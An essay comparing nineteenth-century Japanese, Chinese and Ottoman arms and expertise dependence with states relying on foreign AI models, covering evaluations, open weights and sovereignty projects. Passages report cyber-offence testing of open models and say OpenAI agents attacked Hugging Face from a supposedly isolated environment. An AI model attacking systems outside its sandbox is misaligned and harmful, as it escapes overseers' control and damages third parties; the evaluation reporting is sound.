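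This took a long time. All six battleships Japan had when it went to war with Russia in 1904 came from British yards, and the newest, the *Mikasa*, had cost about £880,000. Its armoured cruisers came from Britain, Italy, Germany and France. When Russian mines sank two of the battleships on one day in May 1904, Japan could not replace them during the war. Two more were under construction in Britain, but they arrived only in 1906. Yokosuka began Japan's first home-built battleship, the *Satsuma*, in 1905. The yard finished it in 1910, 45 years after Verny's contract, using many British components.

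The army became self-sufficient sooner because rifles are easier to make than battleships. In 1880 it adopted a rifle designed by one of its own officers, Murata Tsuneyoshi, and the Tokyo Arsenal produced it in quantity. The rifle replaced a mix of imported models that needed different ammunition. The Osaka Arsenal made field guns, but it cast them in bronze until the 1890s because Japan could not produce enough good steel. Even in 1904 the army had to order shells and guns from abroad when it used up ammunition faster than its arsenals could make it.

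### Jiangnan, Fuzhou and the northern fleet

China started at almost the same time. In 1865 Li Hongzhang and his patron Zeng Guofan set up the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai around a machine shop that Li had bought from an American firm. The arsenal soon received a fifth of the port's customs revenue, and it launched its first steamship in 1868. By the end of 1873 it had made about 4,200 copies of the American Remington rifle. These cost around 17 taels each, compared with about 10 for an imported Remington, and they were worse, so Li's own troops preferred the imports. Jiangnan largely gave up shipbuilding in the mid-1870s because it cost too much.

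The yard at Fuzhou, on the south-east coast, is more like Yokosuka. Zuo Zongtang founded it in 1866, and French engineers under Prosper Giquel ran the works and trained Chinese staff. By 1874 the yard had launched 15 steamships and spent about 5.3 million taels, compared with a planned 3 million. The French contract then ended, and most of the foreigners left.

Chinese engineers kept the yard running and built more advanced ships. In 1888 Fuzhou launched the *Pingyuan*, a steel-hulled armoured ship of about 2,100 tons, under engineers who had studied in France. But the yard's funding had fallen into arrears, and a French squadron had bombarded it in 1884. China never gave Fuzhou the steady series of larger orders that Yokosuka received, and the yard never built a second ship of the *Pingyuan*'s type.

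Li bought ships abroad for the northern, or Beiyang, fleet. The Vulcan yard in Stettin built the battleships *Dingyuan* and *Zhenyuan* for about 6.2 million marks each. Each displaced more than 7,000 tons, carried four 12-inch Krupp guns and had armour up to 14 inches thick. Germany held them back while China was at war with France and let them sail in 1885. Li added smaller cruisers from German and British yards. By 1888 the fleet was the strongest in East Asia, but it received no new major ships after that. In 1891 the Board of Revenue suspended purchases of foreign ships and guns for two years.

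### The Battle of the Yalu

On 17 September 1894 China's Beiyang fleet fought a Japanese fleet near the mouth of the Yalu River, between China and Korea. China had two German-built battleships. No Japanese ship had comparable armour, and the largest displaced little more than half as much as either battleship. After more than four hours China had lost five ships and Japan none, although several Japanese ships were seriously damaged.

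The battleships themselves performed as their builders had promised. Each took well over a hundred hits, and no shell pierced the thick armour around its engines and magazines. One 12-inch shell from the *Zhenyuan* set off ammunition on the Japanese flagship and killed or wounded nearly a hundred men. Japan had fitted each of its three French-designed cruisers with one even bigger gun to defeat the *Dingyuan* and *Zhenyuan*, but the three guns fired only about a dozen times in the whole battle and did little damage.

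Japan's advantage came mainly from smaller guns. Its ships carried more than sixty new quick-firing guns, which could shoot several times as fast as older guns of similar size. They set the upper works of the Chinese ships on fire. China's main ships had none of these guns; the fleet had asked for some before the war but did not get them. Foreign officers on the two Chinese battleships later wrote that the ships had run short of explosive shells.

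The Japanese also handled their ships better. They fought in two squadrons, each in a single line, and the faster one circled the Chinese formation. Early in the battle the blast of the *Dingyuan*'s own guns brought down its bridge and injured Admiral Ding Ruchang. The Chinese fleet fought on with almost no signals, and two of its captains fled.

Japan's quick-firing guns were better technology, so its victory at the Yalu doesn't show that training beat technology. China had no way to keep its ships up to date after buying them. Both fleets in 1894 were mostly foreign purchases, but Japan had kept buying after China stopped. Japan's own shipyards don't explain the difference, since Yokosuka had built only two of its ten main ships and the other eight came from Britain or France.

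### Ottoman production and German rifles

The Ottomans had more experience of making modern weapons than either East Asian state, and around 1800 their foundries and dockyards could still keep up. According to an essay republished by Weapons and Warfare, formal French missions replaced stray foreign experts from the 1780s and gave the Ottomans current plans and models for their ships and guns. In the essay's terms, the empire was a "third-tier producer", a state that successfully copies other states' weapons but doesn't originate new ones.

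It places the real decline after 1850, when weapons began to change too fast and cost too much. Importing the latest weapons was easier than spending time and money on new factories. The government bought a large ironclad fleet from British and French yards in the 1860s and 1870s. The Imperial Arsenal in Istanbul also tried to build ironclads, but the *Hamidiye*, begun in 1874, took almost twenty years and was obsolete when finished.

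The Ottoman army turned to Germany in the 1880s. Yorulmaz's *Arming the Sultan*, a study based on Ottoman, German, British and American archives, describes how German officers in Ottoman service passed on information about rival bids and pressed for Krupp guns to defend the Straits. In February 1887 Paul Mauser left Istanbul with a rifle contract worth nearly 37 million marks, about the price of six ships like the *Dingyuan*. His firm then built a residence near its factory for the Ottoman officers who came to inspect the rifles. Germany supplied all of the army's modern infantry weapons from 1887 to 1903, according to *A call for arms!* (Bennett, 2021).

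Home production shrank over the same years. Yorulmaz cites a British naval attaché who reported that the Ottomans were making a hundred Martini-Henry rifles a week in 1888 and only ten a week in 1890. He sees a significant connection between rising German supply and falling Ottoman output, but the rifle figures alone can't prove it, because any army switching to Mausers would have made fewer of the older, single-shot Martini-Henrys. A stronger sign of dependence is that the arsenal did not go on to make Mausers instead.

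There was still a strong case for buying. Mauser's contract covered about half a million rifles and 50,000 carbines. At a hundred a week, the Ottoman works would have needed 96 years to make half a million rifles. The contract also let the sultan switch to an improved model if Mauser developed one, and he did so within a few years. This kept the infantry's rifles up to date, but every improvement came from the same German factory.

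### Buying in order to learn

Both Japan and the Ottoman Empire bought heavily from abroad, so the amount a state imported does little to predict its later autonomy. Japan used many of its purchases to learn how to build for itself, so that it would need less from the supplier next time. It reserved one ship of a class for its own yard to build, or sent engineers to watch the first one being built, and then gave its yard another order. The Ottomans used their rifle contract to get the best available weapon, but left its manufacture in Germany and did not learn to make it themselves.

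Fuzhou complicates this distinction, because China did learn there. French engineers trained Chinese engineers, who later built an armoured ship by themselves. But the yard lacked steady orders. A yard that builds one advanced ship and then waits years for the next loses workers and falls behind, however good its engineers are.

Jiangnan's rifles show the risk of making things at home for the sake of it. A copy that costs 70 percent more than the original and works less well can be worth making if it teaches the makers how to produce a better and cheaper one. But for troops who had to fight that year, the imported rifle was the right choice. Japan bought battleships abroad for decades for the same reason. Its governments wanted to build them at home, but they prepared to fight Russia with imported ships rather than wait for the Yokosuka shipyard to be ready.

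### Four ways to hold an AI model

A state that wants to use a frontier model, or something close to one, has four main options. It can use a foreign service over the internet, as most dependent states do now. It can license the weights (the learned parameters) of a closed model and run the model on computers in its own country. It can download an open-weight model. Or it can train its own.

The five questions about autonomy apply to all four options, but the question about revenue becomes one about who sets the price, because no AI company collects a country's taxes.

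| | Foreign service | Licensed weights at home | Open-weight model at home | Model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Supplier or its government can end access overnight | Supplier can refuse updates or renewal; an isolated copy may keep running | Nobody can recall the copy; new versions may stop | Nobody else controls the model; chips usually come from abroad |
| Repair and replacement | Supplier only | Mostly the supplier, within the licence | The state can adapt it but usually can't recreate it | The state, if it keeps its staff and computing power |
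| Price | Supplier sets it | Licence fee plus the state's own machines and power | Mostly machines, power and staff | All of these plus training |
| Law | Supplier's contract and home country's law | Local law for the data; the supplier's export law for the weights | Local law and the model's licence | Local law |
| Use | Supplier sets rules and can monitor use | Licence sets rules; the state can keep its use private | The state decides, within the licence | The state decides |

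Sellers often blur the line between a foreign service and licensed weights. A data centre in the buyer's capital may still run a service that the foreign company controls. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes OpenAI's offers to governments as localized access to models that the customer can't inspect or modify. A disconnected system is the closest a customer can get to possessing a closed model. Local staff run it on the customer's premises, with no link to the supplier's network. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell such systems, mainly for defence and intelligence, but Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of them are.

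Export controls can also apply to licensed weights. In January 2025 the United States first imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It rescinded that rule in May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, but, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, it kept the legal powers behind it. A state that relies on licensed weights should find out whether its copy would keep working if the supplier could no longer renew the licence or send updates.

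An open-weight model removes that worry, because the state can run its copy privately for as long as its machines last, and the developer can't change or retire it. A government can also adapt the model to its own language or networks, much as an arsenal can repair and modify an imported gun, but it usually can't produce the next generation from what it has downloaded. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

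The best open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Beijing-based company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes. One copy would need at least eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and a government service with many users would need many copies.

Training a model at home gives a state the most control, but so far it has not produced a frontier model outside the producer states. South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the more ambitious attempts. According to the CNAS index, it has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Under the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fiftieth of the Californian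 threshold for a frontier model. The developers, led by SK Telecom, used 1,024 to 1,536 chips from the American company Nvidia.

### How good an open model is

The case for running an open-weight model domestically depends on how capable the model is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) used two tests and covered only cyber attack.

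ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model, scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that neither model reached the last stage on any task.

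The other test, "The Last Ones", is the simulated corporate network that the strongest closed models got through in six or seven of ten attempts. It has about twenty machines and takes 32 steps to complete, starting from first access.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks that ended in full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
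| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it completed one run, and UK AISI / CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The assessment was preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models' scores. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than the table suggests. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

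The tests are also of limited use to a dependent state because both measured attack rather than defence. They are still relevant, since a defender has to find a weakness before fixing it. Open-weight models have also been used in a real defence. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that same July, Hugging Face used such models in its response, according to The Decoder. But attackers can download the same models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that no one can withdraw it after release. A state that adopts one can therefore keep it, but gains no advantage over opponents who have it too.

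### Whether newer models have changed the gap

The gap is usually measured by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network. Most open models it tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind.

Newer open models have not clearly closed the gap in cyber security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry names GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model on Epoch's combined cyber score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same six-to-seven-month gap in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, so the difference between their figures does not show that open models have fallen further behind.

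Open models are closer in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that, as of 3 December, the best one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day afterwards. Raschka compares only public models, so the gap to the leading companies' private models may be larger.

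A small gap in general ability may also come with a larger gap in the skill a security agency wants. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it kept general programming. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. So the open model with the highest general score may be better for office work, and a lower-scoring one better for testing a network. A ministry would have to run its own tests to find out which model is better for each task.

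Even a lag of a few months matters in AI, which changes much faster than warships did during the decades Japan needed to build a battleship. Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and that closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI has seen came from two closed models in April 2026. Until an open model catches up with a jump like that, a state without access to the closed models has to defend itself with weaker tools.

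Future supply is also uncertain. Meta, whose Llama models many governments have built on, has said that its newer Muse Spark is not suitable for open release in its current form. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points to similar signals from Alibaba in China. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI tools for writing malware and finding vulnerabilities. But Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. A company can't recall a good open model that a state already holds, but the state can't count on the same company to release its next one.

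### What governments are buying

The CNAS index of sovereign AI projects shows which of these options governments outside the United States and China have chosen. The first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, and the August update listed 184. About 59 percent of these projects involve infrastructure such as data centres, 32 percent involve models and 9 percent involve data. Some projects are counted in more than one category.

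Few of these projects are fully domestic. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and an American company takes part in four-fifths of those. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August, but some of those projects may have partners that the government hasn't disclosed.

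Most model projects that name a base model adapt a foreign open-weight one. In the first edition, Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 disclosed uses, France's Mistral for seven and Alibaba's Qwen for five. Qwen had appeared in only one project before 2025. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of model projects now train from scratch, a new high, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all are far behind the frontier.

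Meinhardt and colleagues studied what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer as "sovereignty", and found that the products often change how a customer depends on these companies without ending the dependence. Nvidia, for example, has led or supported "AI factories", complete data centres for AI, in 25 countries. A customer that later switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite much of its software. Microsoft and Amazon promise to go to court if a government orders them to suspend service in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that by promising this, the companies in effect admit that American law still applies to them.

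Smaller companies in other countries usually build on the same foreign chips, clouds or models. Governments can also lose projects they were counting on, as Britain did when OpenAI shelved a planned data-centre programme there in 2026.

### The case for partial control

Partial control still has some value. Many of these products keep government records inside the country, and some have given local researchers their first real access to advanced chips. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and identify where dependence would hurt them most.

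CNAS argues that national data centres only shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That is true, but a supplier can withdraw some layers faster than others. An American order can end access to an online model within hours. Chips that a state owns and operates itself will normally keep working for years, even if it can't buy more. China's German-built battleships were still formidable nine years after delivery, despite the fleet's shortages of guns and shells. A state that already has a model to run on its chips can use those years to find another supplier.

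Even a weak home-trained model can be worth having for a narrow job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model did this better than Meta's much better-known Llama Scout. Apertus is far from the frontier, but the canton needed to keep its documents private and could translate them without a frontier model.

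The comparison with Jiangnan's rifles still applies to more general projects. If a ministry trains a model that costs more and performs worse than one it could download for free, it should be able to name the benefit. That might be confidentiality, support for a language that foreign developers neglect, or a team that will build better models later. To build those later models, the team will also need a customer for them.

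The same reasoning helps with offers from abroad. Nvidia's ready-designed AI factory can be in place in as little as 90 days, which appeals to a government in a hurry, just as Mauser's finished rifles appealed to the sultan. Before signing, the government could ask which parts of the system its own staff will be able to run, repair and replace when the contract ends. If the answer is none, buying may still be right, but the government should count the purchase as equipment and budget separately for learning.

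## Learning from foreign experts without handing them control

A state that has bought a machine still needs people who can run, repair and improve it. Economists call the ability to do this absorptive capacity. People can learn some of the skills from manuals and textbooks. But others are tacit, like a spinner's feel for the thread, and people learn them by working beside someone who has them. Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire therefore hired foreign experts, and each government had to decide how much authority to give them.

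### Japan's hired foreigners

A purchasing agent for the shogunate recommended importing "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with each dead one. The Japanese government went on to hire 2,400 foreigners, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). Over half of that time was in education or in the ministries that built the railways, telegraphs and other public networks.

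Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, traced 2,690 foreign employees up to 1890, including private hires. On average, they stayed about three years and earned 180 yen a month. Western craftsmen in Japan earned 6 to 13 times as much as a Tokyo stonemason, while British workers in France and Norway earned at most 1.5 times the local wage. In 1876, the foreigners' pay made up about 2 percent of Japanese government spending.

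These wages gave every ministry a reason to train replacements. The share of craftsmen among the foreigners fell from 1880, and by 1883 engineers outnumbered craftsmen. Uemura tentatively suggests that Japan first needed foreigners to install and fix machines and, once Japanese workers could do that, needed foreigners who could choose the next machines.

Ericson's *Western “Money Doctors” in Early Meiji Japan* reports that the Finance Ministry had 27 foreign employees in 1874, two in 1889 and none by 1893. The best known was Alexander Shand, a Scottish banker who joined in 1872 on 450 yen a month, when top Japanese officials earned between 400 and 800. The ministry translated and published his manual on bank bookkeeping, and he taught in its school, which produced 341 graduates in five years.

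Officials felt free to overrule Shand. In 1876 he objected to a plan to let the national banks issue notes that holders could not exchange for coin, and warned that it might cause inflation. The ministry went ahead because it wanted the banks to hold the bonds it was giving former samurai in place of their stipends. Ignoring his advice led to inflation, but the ministry had kept control of the decision.

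Replacing foreign engineers took longer. The Imperial College of Engineering opened in Tokyo in 1873 under Henry Dyer, a 24-year-old Scot, and taught in English. *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (Wada, 2024) draws on early graduates' memoirs to show that they struggled to find work in industry. Many private firms couldn't afford them, manufacturing had low prestige, and the graduates clashed with traditional workers. Those who left the government for a private firm owed a penalty of 700 yen, though the Ministry of Public Works seems to have sometimes waived it.

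Juhász and colleagues cite a comparison of cotton mills in the 1890s, which found that mills with at least one college-trained engineer had higher productivity and better returns. Better-run mills may have been more likely to hire engineers, so the comparison can't show how much the engineers contributed.

Japan also used its new engineers to inspect what it bought. In the 1890s the British journal *The Engineer* sent a reporter, Stafford Ransome, to Japan, where he found the government's tests of imported materials "hypercritical". Hashimoto's *Views from England* reports that Ransome blamed young inspectors with much theory and little workshop experience for rejecting goods he considered good enough. Ransome wrote for British exporters, who wanted easier inspections, but his complaint shows that by then Japan had its own people to judge foreign products.

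### When an adviser becomes a commander

Jakob Meckel, a Prussian staff officer, began teaching at Japan's army staff college in 1885. He influenced how the army organised its divisions and general staff, and went home after three years. Another Prussian, Colmar von der Goltz, entered Ottoman service in 1883 and stayed for twelve years. He reformed the military schools and trained a generation of officers, but Sultan Abdulhamid II gave him no troops to command and shelved many of his proposals.

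Foreign advisers can influence policy even when they command no troops. Yorulmaz's *Arming the Sultan* calls the German officers in Istanbul "businessmen in uniform". Ottoman commissions had found no immediate need for large arms purchases, but Goltz and his colleagues warned of a Russian attack and pressed for a larger intake of recruits, who would need rifles. Their advice may have been sincere, since Russia had beaten the empire a few years earlier. But they also served a government that wanted German firms to win the orders, and the sultan had few independent experts who could tell him which advice to discount.

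An adviser becomes a commander when local soldiers have to obey him without a local superior's approval. In 1890, China had to decide whether William Lang, a British officer who had trained its northern fleet and held the title of a Chinese admiral, had that authority. When Admiral Ding Ruchang temporarily left the fleet at Hong Kong, Lang assumed he was in charge, but a senior Chinese captain raised his own flag to claim command. Li Hongzhang backed the captain, and Lang resigned. China kept command of its fleet but lost its chief instructor four years before the Battle of the Yalu.

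The Ottoman government made the opposite choice after its defeat in the Balkan Wars. In December 1913 General Otto Liman von Sanders arrived in Istanbul with a mission of about forty German officers and a contract that put him in command of the army corps garrisoning the capital. Russia protested that a German would control the city beside the Straits. In January 1914 the parties settled the dispute by promoting Liman to a rank too senior for a corps and making him inspector-general. By August he commanded the First Army, which was larger than the corps, and in 1915 he led the defence of Gallipoli. Goltz also returned and took command of an Ottoman army in Mesopotamia.

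Foreign command did not always hurt the Ottomans militarily, since they won at Gallipoli under a foreign commander. The political danger was clearer at sea. In September 1914 the German admiral Wilhelm Souchon took command of the Ottoman fleet, and on 29 October he attacked Russian ports on the Black Sea. The war minister, Enver Pasha, and a few colleagues had approved the attack, but the grand vizier had not. With a foreign admiral in command, this small group could start a war before the rest of the cabinet had agreed to it.

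A government can sometimes give a foreigner real authority and still get it back, as China did at the Fuzhou shipyard. The "foreign directorate" there ended on 16 February 1874, according to the title of Prosper Giquel's own account, *The Foochow Arsenal, and its results*. The Chinese customs service, by contrast, had a foreign head for decades.

### China's students and translators

Yung Wing, a Chinese graduate of Yale, persuaded the Qing government to send 120 boys to school in New England, starting in 1872. The first thirty were between 10 and 14 years old and lived with American families. The students were supposed to stay about fifteen years, but the government recalled them all in 1881.

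The students' sponsors in Beijing had lost ground to conservatives, who disliked how American the boys had become. *Yung Wing's Dream*, a history from Connecticut, also mentions money and an American breach of a treaty with China. *Yung Wing, the Chinese Educational Mission, and Transnational Connecticut* gives more weight to the American military and naval academies' refusal to admit the first candidates. That refusal made the scheme much less useful to a government that wanted officers. According to *Historical Context*, a page from Andover, an American school that taught some of the boys, 43 of the students were in college at the time, 20 of them at Yale.

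Few of the returned students had finished their training. Zhan Tianyou, one of those who had, later built the railway from Beijing to Zhangjiakou without foreign engineers. Some recent scholars credit the returned students with transforming late Qing reform, but *Returning to the Middle Kingdom* (2014) disputes this. The Fuzhou yard had a sounder approach. From 1877 it sent graduates of its own school to Europe as young adults who already knew their trade.

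China also translated a great deal. The Jiangnan Arsenal opened a translation department in 1868, where some fifty Chinese scholars and nine Westerners worked at various times. A Westerner usually explained a passage aloud in Chinese, and a scholar wrote it down. The department produced more than 160 translations, according to Serica's *Kiangnan Arsenal publications* (2012). Across China, missionaries and their Chinese colleagues translated more than 500 Western books between 1861 and 1895, over 70 percent of them scientific or technical.

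Too few readers could use these books. Wright (1996), in *John Fryer and the Shanghai Polytechnic*, argues that translating Western science also required institutions that could pass it on. John Fryer, who led the Jiangnan translators, opened one such institution, the Shanghai Polytechnic, in 1876. But until China abolished its civil service examinations in 1905, an ambitious young man could expect a better career from studying the classics.

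### Counting technical books

Japan changed its own language more. After Perry arrived, the shogunate founded the Institute of Barbarian Books, which produced an English-Japanese dictionary in 1862. A much larger one followed in 1871. The translators built technical terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese readers knew, such as *denshin* ("electric message") for "telegraph". The number of new words entering Japanese each year rose from about 100 before the 1860s to more than 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary.

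Juhász and colleagues studied whether access to technical books in one's own language helped industry grow. They searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on technology, industry, agriculture, commerce and applied science. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. A person who read only Arabic could choose from 71 books.

Japan's National Diet Library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890. The second figure is higher than the 1870 total for any European language except English and French. Most of these books were not translations. Japanese libraries list only 608 translated technical books up to 1900, which is not obviously more than China had. Japan's advantage was that its own authors were writing many technical books.

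The government did much of the early translation. Juhász and colleagues searched biographical dictionaries for everyone who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885, and found that 74 percent of those they could identify were government employees. They consider this a minimum because the dictionaries omit some jobs. But the true share could be lower, since officials were more likely than private translators to have an entry. Not every official translated under orders, either. *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879* finds that many translators used cheap printing to publish their own work.

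### Patents, exports and timing

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues needed to know which industries had the most to learn from them. They took 460 English-language technical manuals, sorted them by industry, and compared their vocabulary with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They call the result "British Patent Relevance". It treats each body of text as a list of word weights and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

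relevance = (sum of patent weight × manual weight for every word) ÷ (length of patent list × length of manual list)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose there were only two words, "spindle" and "hearth", and their weights in the patents were 3 and 1. Yarn manuals that used only "spindle" would score 0.95, and charcoal manuals that used only "hearth" would score 0.32. With the full vocabulary, the scores are much lower, about 0.15 for textile yarn and 0.01 or less for tea, spices and lead.

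They then compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. Across 71 Japanese industries, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster where relevance was one standard deviation higher, and productivity, which they estimated from trade patterns, grew 1.2 points a year faster. These effects are large, but relevance explains only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth among the industries.

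Juhász and colleagues read the effect as causal for three reasons. The scores come from English manuals and British patents, so Japanese translators can't have influenced them by choosing books for industries that were already growing. Other poor countries had the same British technology to learn from, but their exports did not shift towards high-scoring industries. In Japan, the pattern appeared only after the number of technical books had grown, which the researchers show by measuring export growth from 1875 to successively later years.

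| Export growth from 1875 to | Strength of the link with patent relevance (t-statistic) |
|---|---|
| 1880 | −2.11 |
| 1890 | 0.67 |
| 1900 | 2.88 |
| 1910 | 2.48 |

A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to arise by chance. So in 1880, Japan's exports were still growing more slowly in the industries with the most to learn. The link between how much an industry had to learn and how fast its exports grew first became clearly positive in 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji Restoration. A slow effect of either event would have appeared gradually.

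### Other changes in Japan

Japan changed in many other ways in the 1880s and 1890s, including in the value of its currency. Uemura's exchange rates show that the silver yen lost about 16 percent against the pound between 1883 and 1889, which made Japanese goods cheaper in countries that used gold. In 1893 British India stopped minting silver freely, which raised the price of Indian yarn in China, where it competed with Japanese yarn. Both changes helped Japanese manufactures such as yarn, which also had high relevance scores. But Juhász and colleagues still find the link when they leave out either exports to Asia or textiles, so currency is unlikely to explain all of it.

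The share of manufactures in Japan's exports began to rise in 1884 and had roughly tripled by 1896. New banks, railways and a central bank also helped Japanese firms, but they are a weaker explanation for this shift because other countries built banks and railways without the same change in their exports. Victory over China in 1895 came too late to have started the rise.

That early start also complicates the study's interpretation. In 1884 the number of technical books in Japanese was still well below its 1890 level, so books and manufactured exports were growing at the same time, and some of the books may have been published in response to industrial growth.

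The effect of schools is harder to separate from the effect of the books. The share of boys enrolled in elementary school rose from 58 percent in 1879 to 91 percent in 1890. The first classes of college-trained engineers started work in the same years, and they would have helped the same industries as the books did. Juhász and colleagues regard education as a necessary complement to the books, and they can't tell from their data what effect the books would have had without it.

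The comparison with other countries is also weaker than they suggest. They report that countries speaking the four main technical languages show a positive effect like Japan's, but smaller. In their estimates, relevance helped exports much more in those countries than in the rest of the world, but their total effect was close to zero, at about 0.8 percentage points a year compared with 12 in Japan.

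The study makes a good case that technical knowledge available in Japanese helped Japan industrialise. Its larger claim, that such knowledge was necessary for any distant country, depends heavily on one successful case. Juhász and colleagues point out that such knowledge was not enough. China had published over 30,000 technical books by the early 1960s, but sustained growth came only after Mao's death.

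### Learning to test and run foreign AI

For a state that relies on foreign AI, absorptive capacity starts with the ability to evaluate models independently of their suppliers. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute for this purpose in 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up similar bodies in 2024.

Testing costs far less than training a model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which a full attempt by a model to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. The same report found that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on that network to completing more than half of the attack. An institute must also pay for the simulated network and for people who can interpret the results, but many middle-sized states can afford that.

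An institute has to be able to contain the AI systems it tests. OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face because they ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that OpenAI wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that containment is a skill any organisation can practise on its own computers, without owning a frontier model.

Public testing doesn't end dependence, because an institute usually needs the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. It can run its own tests on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 once the weights are public. Ransome's complaint about Japanese inspectors is also relevant to AI evaluators, who may reject good products or miss faults that matter in daily use if they have never run a system in a hospital or a power company. Working in such places for part of their careers would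 help.

Using AI widely is different from learning how it works. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure does not measure whether any department had learned to test, adapt or replace the assistant.

AI companies increasingly send engineers to work inside a customer's organisation. These engineers can teach a great deal, as Shand did, if the contract sets an end date and names the local staff who will take over. But an engineer who can change a ministry's system without local approval, or who is the only person able to restart it, has a commander's power even if their contractual role is "support". A ministry could test whether it depends on the supplier by running the system for a week without any of the supplier's staff.

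Finding people to take over is difficult because many AI researchers work in the producer states. The research group MacroPolo found that 42 percent of the leading researchers who published at a major conference in 2022 worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. These figures are four years old, but few dependent states can match the salaries at the leading companies. Japan could afford to pay foreigners many times the local wage because it needed most of them for only about three years.

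Training more graduates doesn't solve the problem if they have nowhere to work. Wada's engineers had skills that Japanese industry could not yet use, and their modern equivalents can easily move abroad. A public institute gives them a first job. Some will still leave for the AI companies, but those who return will bring back tacit knowledge.

### Whether AI makes learning cheaper

Some of the work that took Japan decades now takes little time or money. In the 1850s and 1860s, Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton mill, depended on an English book about spinning that he couldn't read. He had it translated into Dutch, which he could read, but the translation took a year. A language model can translate such a book into Japanese in minutes and answer questions about it.

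There is good evidence that a model can teach, not just translate. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 194 Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons, and the students were unusually able.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a high school in Turkey, where Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Those students solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than students without it, but scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

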